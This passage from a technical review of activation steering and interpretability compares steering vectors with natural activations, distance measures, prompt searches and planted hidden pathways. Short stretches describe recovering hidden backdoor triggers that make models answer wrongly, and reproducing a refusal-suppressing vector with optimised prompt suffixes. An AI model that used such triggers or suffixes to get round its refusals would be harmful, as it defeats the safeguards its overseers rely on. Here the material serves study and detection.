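| Function vector at natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Natural difference, enlarged to the vector's size | 0.612 | −0.101 |
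| Function vector for another task, same size | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction, same size | 0.175 | −0.316 |

Both predictions failed. The natural activation had almost no effect when copied at one layer, and the vector had almost no effect at natural size. The effective vector was about 77 times as long as the median natural difference in Qwen (210.80 versus 2.74) and about 26 times as long in Llama (20.22 versus 0.78).

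In the comparisons at equal size, only the right function vector helped in Llama. In Qwen, the vector for a different task and the enlarged natural difference both worked slightly better than the right function vector. Much of the effect in Qwen therefore seems to come from a large push in any of several directions. Each model was tested on a different task and at a different layer, so these results may not reflect a general difference between Qwen and Llama.

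The natural activation may have failed for a less interesting reason. Shih and colleagues made their edits after the seventh or eighth block, about a quarter of the way through each model. At that depth, the last token may not yet have collected much information about the task from the examples. The tiny natural differences fit this explanation. Later layers would normally collect the rest, but in the shuffled run they have only shuffled examples to draw from. Copying the natural activation would then do little because the task isn't stored there yet. The steering vector might work by pushing later layers into the states they would normally reach.

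One follow-up experiment counts against the idea that the steering vector quickly sets off a natural task state that can sustain itself. The experiment added the vector at the usual layer and subtracted it at a later one, while keeping all the changes it had caused in between. If such a state had formed by then, the effect should have survived. In all fourteen cases tested, the task-specific effect disappeared unless the vector was subtracted late in the network, around blocks 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama. The models seem to need the added vector for most of the computation.

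They also tested whether the vector signals the right answer regardless of its label. They assigned the right answer to one of two arbitrary labels, then swapped the labels. The unedited models mostly followed the new assignment, but the vector's effect did not.

These results are strong evidence that two effective vectors did not restore the natural state at the edited site. They don't show that steering vectors in general are 26 or 77 times too large. Shih and colleagues chose settings where steering worked well and edited only the last token of the prompt. Persona vectors are built differently, and researchers usually add them at many positions, so they need separate measurements.

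### An edited state that the model goes on to use

Shih and colleagues show that a single activation can redirect a model by itself, in a task where they knew where the model stored a value and what it should do with that value next. If this were never possible, copying one natural activation would be an unfair test.

They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves through eight states and write down the state after each move. In one version, the states are the quaternions ±1, ±i, ±j and ±k, and each move multiplies the current state by i, j or one of their inverses. The letter is easy to work out from the moves, but the sign depends on their order (ij = k but ji = −k), so the model has to keep track of the sign. A second version uses the eight symmetries of a square, where order also matters.

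The edit changes the sign inside the model but leaves the written text alone. At the token that records the current sign, Shih and colleagues calculated the average activation $\mu$ for each state. They then added the difference between two averages, restricted to a 16-dimensional subspace:

$$\tilde h = h + \Pi\,\big(\mu(\tilde s) - \mu(s)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the true state, $\tilde s$ is the same state with the opposite sign, and $\Pi$ projects onto the subspace. Suppose the state given in the text is k and the edit changes the stored value to −k. If the next move multiplies by i, a model that uses the edited value should continue with +j, because i(−k) = j. If the next move multiplies by j, it should continue with −i.

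The model's next sign agreed with the edited state in 80% of cases for the quaternions and 91% for the square. Edits of the same rank in random directions produced agreement in about 2% of cases. When Shih and colleagues changed the next move, the answer changed accordingly, so the edit had not just inserted a particular answer. In Mistral-7B, trained in the same way, agreement was 93% for the quaternions and 94% for the square.

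They then replaced the constructed edit with an activation from a single run in which the model was actually in the other state. They chose source runs whose next sign differed from the one the current move required. The model followed the current move in 80% of cases for the quaternions and about 90% for the square, and repeated the sign from the source run in the rest. One real occurrence of the state therefore worked as well as the constructed edit. This nearly meets the proposed standard, since a natural input produces the state and the state has the predicted effect. However, the natural activation was still in an artificial context, because the preceding text recorded the opposite sign.

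The edit worked on the model trained to write down the steps, but models trained to give only the final state performed at chance under the same edit, as did the original pretrained model. When the trained model wrote its own steps instead of receiving correct ones, agreement with the edited state was 66% for the quaternions and 90% for the square. Nobody has comparable knowledge of where a chat model stores a persona, or a comparable rule for predicting what should follow from it.

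Shih and colleagues also built a function vector for the quaternion task, and it produced the intended next state in 64% of new cases. The vector was about twice as long as the edit to the stored sign, and at most 13.4% of its squared length lay in the subspace that holds the sign. Someone who checked only the answers would mistake it for a slightly weaker version of the sign edit.

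## How close and how natural a match must be

A prompt approximately reproduces an edited run if its activations lie within some tolerance of the edited ones at every site that the finding depends on. Few of the searches that Mishra and colleagues ran aimed at this directly. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, does aim at it, using a difference-of-means vector that makes a model answer in German. Akar builds it from German and English versions of the same questions and answers, adds it at a few fixed tokens between the user's message and the reply, records the steered activations, and looks for a suffix $s$ to the message $x$ that minimises

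$$L(s)=\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i}\lVert h_{\ell,i}(xs)-\tilde h_{\ell,i}\rVert^2 .$$

The sums run over four layers and the fixed tokens. The search swaps one suffix token at a time, as greedy coordinate gradient does.

The suffixes reproduced the vector's effect on the model's language almost perfectly. Some prompt was bound to do this, since a prompt can simply ask for an answer in German, so the remaining loss is more interesting. That loss is hard to interpret by itself because a total over many sites can be low despite a large mismatch at the one token that matters, and squared distance is only one way to measure a mismatch.

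### Measures of closeness can disagree

Suppose that an activation has only three entries. On natural text, the first varies widely with the topic (standard deviation 8), the second reflects malice (2), and the third hardly varies at all (0.5). The three are uncorrelated. A neutral question produces (8, 0, 0), and steering adds 4 to the second entry, giving (8, 4, 0). Later layers compute a malice score by subtracting the third entry from the second, so steering raises the score from 0 to 4. A search returns five prompts:

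| Prompt | Activation | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity | Mahalanobis distance | Gap in second entry | Gap in malice score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | (8, 0, 0) | 4.00 | 0.89 | 2.00 | 4 | 4 |
| A | (8, 2, 1) | 2.24 | 0.97 | 2.24 | 2 | 3 |
| B | (12, 6, 0) | 4.47 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 2 | 2 |
| C | (2, 3, 0) | 6.08 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| D | (8, 4, 3) | 3.00 | 0.95 | 6.00 | 0 | 3 |
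| E | (8, 0, −4) | 5.66 | 0.80 | 8.25 | 4 | 0 |

Every measure picks a different prompt as the best match.

Euclidean (straight-line) distance favours A, but it treats all directions alike, whereas models are more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, shifted activations in the middle of GPT-2 Small by up to 101 units, where two real activations are 81.59 units apart on average, and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. Shifts in completely random directions had less effect than equally long shifts in directions that matched the natural variation of the activations. The effect typically stayed small for short shifts, then rose steadily as they got longer. A small mismatch may therefore be harmless, but how small it must be depends on its direction.

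A Euclidean tolerance doesn't carry over from one model to another either. In the collision tests by Nikolaou and colleagues, the closest pair of last-layer states was 0.620 apart in Llama-3.1-8B and 9.020 apart in Phi-4-mini. A tolerance of 2 would be more than three times the Llama distance but less than a quarter of the Phi distance.

Cosine similarity compares directions and ignores length, so B scores 1 although it is one and a half times as long as the steered state. Ignoring length is partly justified, because each layer normalises the vector it reads. But the layer then adds its output to the unnormalised vector, and the same output changes a long vector's direction less than a short one's. A high score can also be misleading, because the original question already scores 0.89.

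Akar describes a related method, Steering-SSR, that sets a target cosine similarity between the prompt's activation and the steering vector at each layer. This constrains one number per layer and leaves the rest of the activation unconstrained.

Mahalanobis distance allows for the fact that natural activations vary more in some directions than in others:

$$d_M(a,b)=\sqrt{(a-b)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(a-b)} ,$$

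where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of natural activations. In the example, it simply divides each difference by that entry's standard deviation. C wins because it differs from the steered state mainly in topic, which varies a lot anyway, while D is far away because its third entry is off by six standard deviations.

The matrix is hard to estimate. For activations with 2,048 entries, it contains about 2.1 million separate numbers, and if there are fewer samples than entries, the estimate has no inverse. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) therefore first reduces the activations to the few directions in which they vary most. This can discard the differences that reveal a poor match. In the example, keeping only the two most variable directions would remove the third entry and make D a perfect match.

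Vogels and colleagues use the distance to limit steering, without searching for a prompt. They measure how far a steered activation is from the average activation on prompts that show the desired behaviour. The steered activation counts as in-distribution if this distance is below the 95th percentile of the natural activations' own distances from that average. They choose the largest steering strength that stays within this limit. If none does, they use the one that comes closest, so the result can still be out of distribution.

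A state can be within the limit and still be far from any natural state. *Genesis Steering* (2026) states the assumption needed to rule this out, which is that natural activations are equally dense at all points with the same Mahalanobis distance from the average. The assumption would fail if the states for the seven days of the week lay on a ring, because the centre of the ring would be at distance zero although no day produced it. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found a similar problem in practice with questions such as "What is four days after Monday?". Steering in a straight line between two states produced outputs far from the model's natural ones, while steering along a curve fitted to the natural activations kept the outputs much closer to the natural ones.

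If a claim concerns only some directions, a researcher can compare the states in those directions alone. This comparison suits the claim that the second entry stores malice, and D matches that entry exactly. But it is informative only if natural texts differ in that direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) projected activations onto the line between the average activations with and without a behaviour. The two groups were clearly separate for behaviours that responded well to steering, but overlapped for others, so a prompt without the behaviour could match a prompt with it.

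The remaining option is to compare the states' effects. A researcher can measure the difference in next-token probabilities, later-layer activations, or finished answers. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) uses a version called naturalness energy, which adds up how far the model's outputs stray from a curve through its natural outputs as steering moves the activation along a path. The result depends on which effect the researcher measures. When Akar tried to reproduce a vector that suppresses refusals, the suffixes did well if success meant avoiding stock refusal phrases, but only partly succeeded according to a stricter classifier.

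Different internal states can also produce the same effect. E gives exactly the right malice score without changing the malice entry. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for studying the reward models that score a language model's answers during training, considers both effect and distance. It flags patched activations that are far from natural ones by Mahalanobis distance, and labels them harmless if they have little effect and pernicious if they have a large one.

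A researcher should choose a measure that suits the claim before searching for a match. If the researcher can pick from five measures after the search, almost any prompt can look like a match. For a claim about a direction, it makes sense to require agreement in that direction and in the effect, and to report the distance between the whole vectors so that readers can see how much else differs.

### A relative scale

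Raw distances are easier to judge against the distance from which the search started. As an illustration, rather than an established standard, let $x$ be the original prompt, $x'$ the candidate and $\tilde h$ the steered state, and define

$$\rho = \frac{d(h(x'),\tilde h)}{d(h(x),\tilde h)} .$$

A value of 0 is an exact match. A value of 1 or more means the search found nothing closer than the unedited prompt. In the example, A scores 0.56 by Euclidean distance and 1.12 by Mahalanobis distance, while C scores 1.52 and 0.45, so which of them counts as progress depends on the distance measure.

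On this scale, the token-by-token search by Mishra and colleagues mostly scored 1 because it usually returned the original question. In Llama, the prompts with added examples all scored above 1. A prompt can score above 1 and still match along the steering direction. The prompt in the earlier example, with a 5-unit edit and 12 units of other movement, would score 12/5, or 2.4, for the whole vector and 0 in that direction.

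Very strong steering also distorts the score. The function vector for translation in Llama was about 26 times as long as the natural difference between a prompt that demonstrated the task and one that didn't. Even if that difference had pointed exactly along the vector, the prompt that demonstrated the task would have scored about 25/26, or 0.96. A score near 1 can therefore mean that the edit is too large for any natural state to match.

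Natural variation can help researchers choose a tolerance, which the scale doesn't determine. A researcher could record the activations for a large set of real conversations, then measure how far the activations for each new conversation are from their nearest neighbour in the set. If a steered state is no farther from its nearest neighbour than most new conversations are, there is little reason to call it unnatural at that site. This test is stricter than comparing the state with the average activation. For example, if natural activations form a ring, a state at the centre would match the average but fail this test, because it is far from every real activation.

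### Testing the search on known targets

When a search finds nothing, the result is informative only if the same search succeeds on states that some prompt is known to produce. Such a test is a positive control. Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that a matching prompt exists, and let $r$ be the share of known matches that the search finds. If the search never reports a false match, a failure changes the probability to

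$$P(\text{match exists}\mid\text{failure})=\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r)+(1-p)} .$$

If there is a 50% chance that a match exists and the search finds 30% of known matches, then finding none lowers that chance to $0.35/(0.35+0.5)$, or about 41%. A search that finds 90% would lower it to 9%, and one that finds 99% to 1%.

Repeating a weak search helps if its failures are independent. If each search finds 30% of matches, ten independent searches would all miss an existing match with probability $0.7^{10}$, or 2.8%. If a match was 50% likely to exist beforehand, ten failed searches would lower that probability to just under 3%. But repeated runs of the same method tend to fail on the same difficult targets, so the fair way to measure $r$ is to give the method all ten runs on each known target and count how many targets it finds at least once.

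The known targets must also resemble the real one. SipIt recovered the natural prompts in the experiments by Mishra and colleagues, but that test covered only exact matches to prompts of a known length. They report no similar test for the added examples, GEPA or the soft prefixes. A suitable control for a persona vector would be the state that a malicious instruction produces, with the instruction hidden from the search. If the search can't find any prompt that reproduces this state, its failure on the steered state is only weak evidence that no natural prompt reproduces that one.

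To test a search for approximate matches, the researcher can first shift the activations of a known prompt by the permitted distance, then check whether the search finds a prompt within that distance of the shifted activations. At least one exists, because the known prompt is exactly at the limit.

Akar adds a useful comparison by replacing the suffix's tokens with vectors that the search can set to any value. The best match with these vectors should be at least as good as the best match with real tokens. If the vectors get much closer to the steered state than the tokens do, either real tokens can't get as close or the search missed better ones. If the vectors also stay far away, and the optimisation hasn't got stuck, more searching over suffixes of that length is unlikely to help.

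### Gibberish, fluent text and likely text

A prompt that closely matches the internal state may still be one that nobody would write. A meaningless string, like a noise image that matches a photograph's activations, shows only that some input can produce the state. However, anyone who finds the string can put the model into that state by typing it.

Fluent text is more useful than a random string because people can understand it. If a search for the "evil" state returns a conversation about revenge, a researcher can write other conversations about revenge and test whether they also produce the state. But fluent text can still be very rare, such as a request for career advice on behalf of a medieval executioner.

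The probability that a language model assigns to a text is a poor estimate of how often people will write it. This probability falls with every added token, so a long, typical conversation can get a lower probability than a short, strange one. Averaging over tokens corrects for length, but the average measures only how predictable the wording is.

A researcher needs records of real use to show that a state arises in practice. The simplest approach is to run the unedited model on real conversations and look for activations within the tolerance. This can also put an upper limit on how common the state is. If none of a million randomly chosen conversations matches, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a million conversations with similar users would match. The limit may not hold for attackers, who may write prompts that no such sample contains.

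### The price of fluency

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) measures how well searches can find fluent text that produces a chosen internal effect. In 205 of its 715 tasks, the search has to activate a particular sparse-autoencoder feature as strongly as possible. This is much easier than reproducing a whole activation, because the search only has to maximize a single number.

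They started from evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO), which swaps tokens using gradients and looks for a text $t$ that maximises

$$f(t)+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i .$$

Here $f(t)$ is the feature's activation, $p_i$ is the probability a language model gives to token $i$, and $n$ is the number of tokens. A larger $\lambda$ produces more fluent text. EPO keeps the best text for each of several values of $\lambda$, so it returns texts with different trade-offs between activation and fluency.

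A search that swaps single tokens can get stuck when an improvement requires changing several at once. Graham and colleagues tried two remedies. In EPO-Assist, GPT-4o proposes new texts every 50 steps, based on the best ones so far. In EPO-Inpainting, a second language model rewrites much of the text every 15 steps but keeps the quarter of the tokens that most activate the feature.

In one study, researchers accepted texts whose average cross-entropy, the negative log probability per token, was between 3 and 9. Values below 3 often indicated repetition. Five people rated 80 sentences for fluency, and their ratings agreed closely with this measure (a rank correlation of 0.94). The upper limit is generous, though. With natural logarithms, the typical token probability is about 1 in 20 at a value of 3 and 1 in 8,100 at a value of 9.

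The results within this range for the 102 features from Gemma-2-2B were as follows. Activations are relative to the highest activation among example texts from a training corpus.

| Method | Average peak activation | Features with an acceptable text |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy coordinate gradient (no fluency term) | 2.11 | 80 |
| EPO | 3.11 | 101 |
| EPO-Assist | 3.56 | 101 |
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 | 101 |
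| GPT-4o, given a description and examples | 0.45 | 75 |
| Corpus examples | 0.85 | 99 |

Without a fluency term, most of the texts were too improbable to count. GPT-4o's texts were fluent but activated the features weakly. EPO-Inpainting did best overall, although it beat ordinary EPO on only 60% of the features. The averages depend heavily on a few features whose activations reached more than 20 times the corpus maximum.

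Validation needs a text that activates a feature about as strongly as the edit does, not as strongly as possible. A text that pushes a feature to almost four times its highest value in the corpus examples is a poor match for an edit that sets it to a normal level. But the result does show that fairly fluent text can produce unusually high values, so text may be able to match an edit that triples a feature's strength if only that feature has to match. The texts also exposed errors in some feature descriptions. One feature responded mainly to the number "1", but its automatic description omitted this, and GPT-4o failed to activate the feature because it relied on that description.

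The 500 story tasks show why a fluency score isn't enough. The search had to rewrite one sentence of a short story so that a different word became likely at the end. Graham and colleagues inspected 20 stories and found that EPO had inserted the desired word in eight. In a story about a healthcare plan, where the desired word was "rash", meaning hasty, EPO wrote "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache". GPT-4o did better than EPO on 87.5% of the stories, but it had been told the desired word.

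The last ten tasks work as a positive control because Graham and colleagues used models with known hidden triggers. Some gave wrong answers whenever a password appeared. EPO found a one-token password in 5.1% of its attempts and never found a two- or three-token password. It had to search by the model's output, which doesn't show when part of a password is correct. By the formula above, a failed attempt to find a one-token password would lower a 50% probability that the password exists only to about 49%.

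The search worked much better with an internal target. One model answered wrongly when a system log indicated an audit, and EPO never recovered this trigger from the output alone. Graham and colleagues then trained a linear probe to detect the trigger in the model's activations and searched for text that moved the activations in the probe's direction. These texts were much closer to the real trigger and nearly always produced wrong answers. Training the probe required examples of the trigger, but researchers also need examples to build a persona vector. A search for a steered state may therefore be easier than a search for the behaviour it causes.

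Akar optimizes a suffix toward an internal target. Partway through the search, another language model rewrites the suffix as fluent text, and the search continues from that version. Because $L(s)$ contains no penalty for improbable text, later token swaps can make the suffix unreadable again. Adding the fluency term from EPO would discourage this but would probably make the match less accurate.

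## How unnatural states mislead, and whether distance reveals it

Even a successful search usually leaves some distance between the edited state and its natural match. Whether that distance matters depends on how the later layers process the difference. Grant and colleagues show that divergence from natural states can have no effect, or can make a network reach the expected answer through a computation it never uses on real inputs.

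### Why most edits diverge

The disc example from the start, where combining two natural points gave a point outside the disc, is typical. Grant and colleagues prove that exchanging coordinates keeps every result inside a set only if each value of one coordinate can occur with every combination of values in the others. For example, if exchanges never leave the set, and 2, 5 and 1 occur somewhere in it as first, second and third entries, then (2, 5, 1) must also belong to it, because it results from copying the 5 and then the 1 into a natural activation whose first entry is 2. If the set also contains the straight line between any two of its points, it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes. DAS exchanges coordinates after a change of basis, so the same argument applies in the new coordinates.

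The proof shows that some exchanges produce activations outside the natural set, but not how far outside. Grant and colleagues used the earth mover's distance for the measurements described at the start, which found divergence in all three kinds of edit. This distance is the average that points have to travel to turn one cloud of activations into another.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

In the simplest harmless case, the next weight matrix $W$ maps the edit to zero. If $v$ is added to the state $h$ and $Wv=0$, then $W(h+v)=Wh$, and everything after that multiplication stays the same. Divergence from natural states can also be harmless when it does change the result of the multiplication. Suppose later layers use only the sign of some entry, which is usually 3 in texts about finance and 8 in texts about sport. Copying the 3 into a text about sport creates a combination that never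 occurs naturally, but the output doesn't change.

Divergence is pernicious when it undermines the researcher's claim, for example by activating a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that has four inputs and three units:

$$
\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1+0.25h_2+0.5h_4-0.5)\\
u_2 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2-0.5)\\
u_3 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4)
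\end{aligned}
$$

The network answers A if the three units add up to more than zero, and B otherwise. There are two natural states for each answer. The average A state minus the average B state is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the researcher adds this vector to both B states:

| State | Activation | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
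| B1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B1 patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B2 patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The patch changes the answer to A in both B1 and B2. In B2 it works through $u_1$ and gives the three units exactly the values they have in A1. In B1 it works only through $u_3$, which is zero in every natural state. A researcher who looked only at the answers would count both as successes.

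Distance can't separate the two cases, because both patched states are 0.87 from their nearest natural state and 0.5 from the line between A1 and A2. Grant and colleagues point out that moving patched B1 to the closest point on that line removes the effect, which they take as confirmation that divergence caused it. But the same correction also removes the effect in B2, where the patch worked through a unit that A1 uses. The corrected state, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), is the average of A1 and A2, and the network outputs B for it, so an average of natural states can also be unnatural.

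An edit can also cause a dormant change, which affects behaviour only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, C, and a number $c$ that represents the context. The score for A is now $u_1+u_2+0.5u_3$, the score for B is always 0.25, and the score for C is $u_3+c-1$. For patched B1, A and B tie at 0.25 (the network resolves ties in favour of A), while C scores $c-0.5$. The network therefore answers A up to $c=0.75$ and C above that. In the natural states $u_3$ is zero, so C can't win until $c$ exceeds 1.25. A researcher who tested the patch only with $c$ below 0.75 would miss the wrong answers it produces between 0.75 and 1.25. Grant and colleagues recommend testing edits in different contexts, although nobody can test them all.

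### Directions that work although the model does not use them

DAS is especially prone to this problem because its training rewards any direction that produces the predicted answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) demonstrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network that copies its input. The network maps $x$ to three units, $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2+h_3$. Only the third unit carries the value to the output, because the output ignores the first and the second is always zero.

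If the target input is 1 and the source input is 5, exchanging the third unit gives the state (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Exchanging along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$ instead gives the same output. The difference between the two runs is (4, 0, 4), and its component along this direction is (2, 2, 0), so the edited state is (3, 2, 1). The inputs differ in the first unit, and the exchange carries part of that difference into the second unit, which natural inputs never activate but which changes the output. The output therefore doesn't distinguish this direction from the one the network actually uses.

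The edit is also only half as long as the natural difference. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that a learned exchange is never longer than the natural difference, because it copies only part of it. Unlike the oversized function vectors, such an edit can activate a hidden pathway while staying within the scale of natural states.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 Small. The model has to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". They used DAS to find a direction that stores which name came first, then exchanged the values along it between sentences with the names in opposite order. They measured how much this reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of more than 100% means the model on average prefers the wrong name.

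| Site | Learned direction | Same direction without the disconnected part | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden units of one MLP | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after the same layer | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, the disconnected part is what the output matrix maps to zero. Without it, most of the edit's effect disappeared, and exchanging the whole activation slightly helped the model get the right answer. In the residual stream, the disconnected part is what the three attention heads most responsible for the task don't read, and all three edits had similar effects.

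Makelov and colleagues expect many MLPs to contain such directions. This MLP has 3,072 hidden units, and at least 2,304 dimensions of their activations don't affect its output, so inputs can differ in many ways that have no effect. Other directions would change the answer if something activated them. DAS only has to combine a direction of each kind. When the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. This is good evidence that such a direction needn't reflect anything the MLP has learned.

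*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), written by several of DAS's developers, disputes both the argument and the evidence. It first applies the test to the third unit of the copying network, which everyone agrees is the right direction. Part of this direction, (0, −0.4, 0.8), does not affect the output, and removing it leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Exchanging along the remaining vector moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. By this measure the right direction loses 80% of its effect, so the test would reject it.

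However, this calculation leaves the remaining vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues patch along the vector's line, which means rescaling it to length 1, and the output is then exactly 5. Rescaling therefore removes the loss entirely here, although Wu and colleagues write that it would make the loss larger. The misleading direction also passes the rescaled test, because the output depends on only one combination of the units and the relevant part of both directions lies along that combination. The copying network is therefore too simple to show whether the test works. In GPT-2's MLP, the output depends on up to 768 dimensions, so a direction can fail the test, as the learned one did.

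Wu and colleagues' criticism of the GPT-2 result is stronger. Exchanging the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. The preference can fall sharply without changing the answer. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference falls by about 50%, but the right name is still the more likely answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components usually contribute to an answer, so one that consistently shifts the preference halfway is important. They also reported misleading directions for facts, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in, but they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may simply insert the other answer.

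The two teams agree on most of the facts. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, their directions changed 4% of answers in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream, close to the original results. Wu and colleagues object mainly to the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations will generally vary in directions the next layer ignores, and that an edit that exploits this reveals something true about the network's geometry. This is a reasonable defence of a claim about what an edit can do, but it doesn't support the claim that the MLP stores the order of the names in ordinary use.

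Alternatively, the MLP may store the order in two places whose effects cancel out. Grant and colleagues construct a case like this, with output $h_1-h_2+\tfrac12h_3+\tfrac12h_4$. The target (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1 and the source (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. The first two entries cancel in every natural state, but replacing only the target's second entry with the source's gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and an output of −1. Grant and colleagues consider such cancellation unlikely in practice. Makelov and colleagues agree, because it would have to occur in nearly every MLP that contains a misleading direction.

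Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS on the residual stream, because every earlier component must pass its information through it. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice, but searches for parts of the activation that vary independently of each other rather than those with the largest effect. In the copying network, this would favour the direction (1, 0, 1), the only one in which natural activations vary. Exchanging along it gives (5, 0, 5), the same state that an input of 5 produces.

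### Pathways planted on purpose

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful edits used a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, made this knowable by adding hidden pathways to four models: Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-2 Small and two sizes of Pythia, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each planted unit reads the input $\tilde x$ of an MLP two or four layers after the edited site and computes

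$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(u\cdot\tilde x - b).$$

Here $u$ is a chosen direction, and $b$ is slightly higher than the largest value of $u\cdot\tilde x$ on any prompt in the benchmark. The unit is therefore zero on all of these prompts, and the model's answers don't change. The unit becomes active only if an edit pushes $u\cdot\tilde x$ above $b$ at the later layer.

In some versions, the planted units affect the answer directly. In others, they push either one or 64 existing neurons beyond their usual values. The hardest version to detect spreads the effect over 128 neurons and keeps each within its natural range, so only the combination of values is unusual.

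The models had to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", or between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions, including full patches, mean-difference patches and DAS exchanges. They then switched the planted pathways off, and counted an intervention as a wrong-mechanism success if it produced the intended answer only with the pathways on.

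A useful warning sign would give these cases higher scores than genuine successes. Liu and Chen measured this with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine success, with ties counting as half. A perfect measure has an AUROC of 1, and guessing has an AUROC of 0.5. Below 0.5, the measure tends to give genuine successes the higher scores.

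The ranges below cover all four models. "Visible" pathways push single neurons outside their natural range, while "in-range" pathways produce only unusual combinations.

| Measure | He/she, visible | He/she, in-range | Is/are, visible | Is/are, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural state | 0.21–0.44 | 0.25–0.46 | 0.22–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Distance to a local flat fit of natural states (local PCA) | 0.21–0.43 | 0.25–0.46 | 0.22–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
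| Mahalanobis distance | 0.32–0.73 | 0.40–0.60 | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Clamping later neurons | 0.82–0.94 | 0.39–0.70 | 0.88–1.00 | 0.63–0.94 |
| Clamping after a local projection | 0.82–0.93 | 0.48–0.85 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.75–0.90 |

On the he/she task, the nearest-neighbour and local-PCA distances scored below chance for every model and every type of pathway. The lowest score was 0.21, which means the genuine success was farther from natural states in about 79% of pairs. A researcher who discarded the most distant edits would have thrown out mostly genuine successes.

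Liu and Chen suggest that a small push can change the answer through a planted pathway, whereas a genuine success often needs a larger push. This difference depends partly on how strong they made the pathways. Exceeding the limit by one natural standard deviation shifts the log odds between the two answers by about 3, which multiplies the odds by about 20. With weaker pathways, edits would have to go farther to succeed, and distance might be better at revealing the misleading ones.

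Distance was more useful when failed edits were included. Across all edits, the same two measures scored between 0.53 and 0.84 at finding those in which the planted pathways supplied more than half of the decision margin. A large distance was therefore a sign that a pathway might be active, but it didn't help find active pathways among the successful edits that a researcher would report.

Nadaf's library, which labels patches harmless or pernicious, has both problems. By default, it flags an activation whose Mahalanobis distance exceeds 2, and labels it pernicious if the patch has at least 10% of the original effect. If natural activations with 2,048 entries followed the Gaussian distribution that the library fits, their typical distance would be about $\sqrt{2048}$, or 45. Without rescaling, the default would flag nearly all of them. The effect threshold doesn't help, because an edit that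 works through the natural mechanism also has a large effect.

Liu and Chen's own test looks at what happens after the edited site. For each later MLP neuron, they record its range in natural runs that give the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.2% of values. They then repeat the edited run with every neuron held within its range. If $m$ is the margin between the two answers after the edit and $m_c$ is the margin with clamping, the score is

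$$\frac{\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{sign}(m)\,(m-m_c)\big)}{\text{typical natural margin}} .$$

Suppose an edit produces "she" with a margin of 4, clamping reduces the margin to 1, and natural runs typically have a margin of 3. The score is then 1. In the small network of Grant and colleagues, clamping would hold $u_3$ at zero and remove the effect of patching B1. The effect of patching B2 would remain, because 0.25 is a normal value for $u_1$.

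The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 on visible pathways, but Liu and Chen acknowledge that much of this success is built into the setup. A planted unit that acts directly on the answer has a natural range of exactly zero, so clamping it to that range switches it off. This is almost the same operation used to define a wrong-mechanism success.

Clamping was much less reliable on the in-range pathways, which are a fairer test. It scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. Liu and Chen partly solved this by first moving each later layer's activations to the closest point on a flat surface fitted to nearby natural activations. That raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models and on Qwen's is/are task. On the he/she task, the adjusted method scored 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen, so a researcher would have learned almost nothing from it in those two cases.

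### Keeping the search away from hidden pathways

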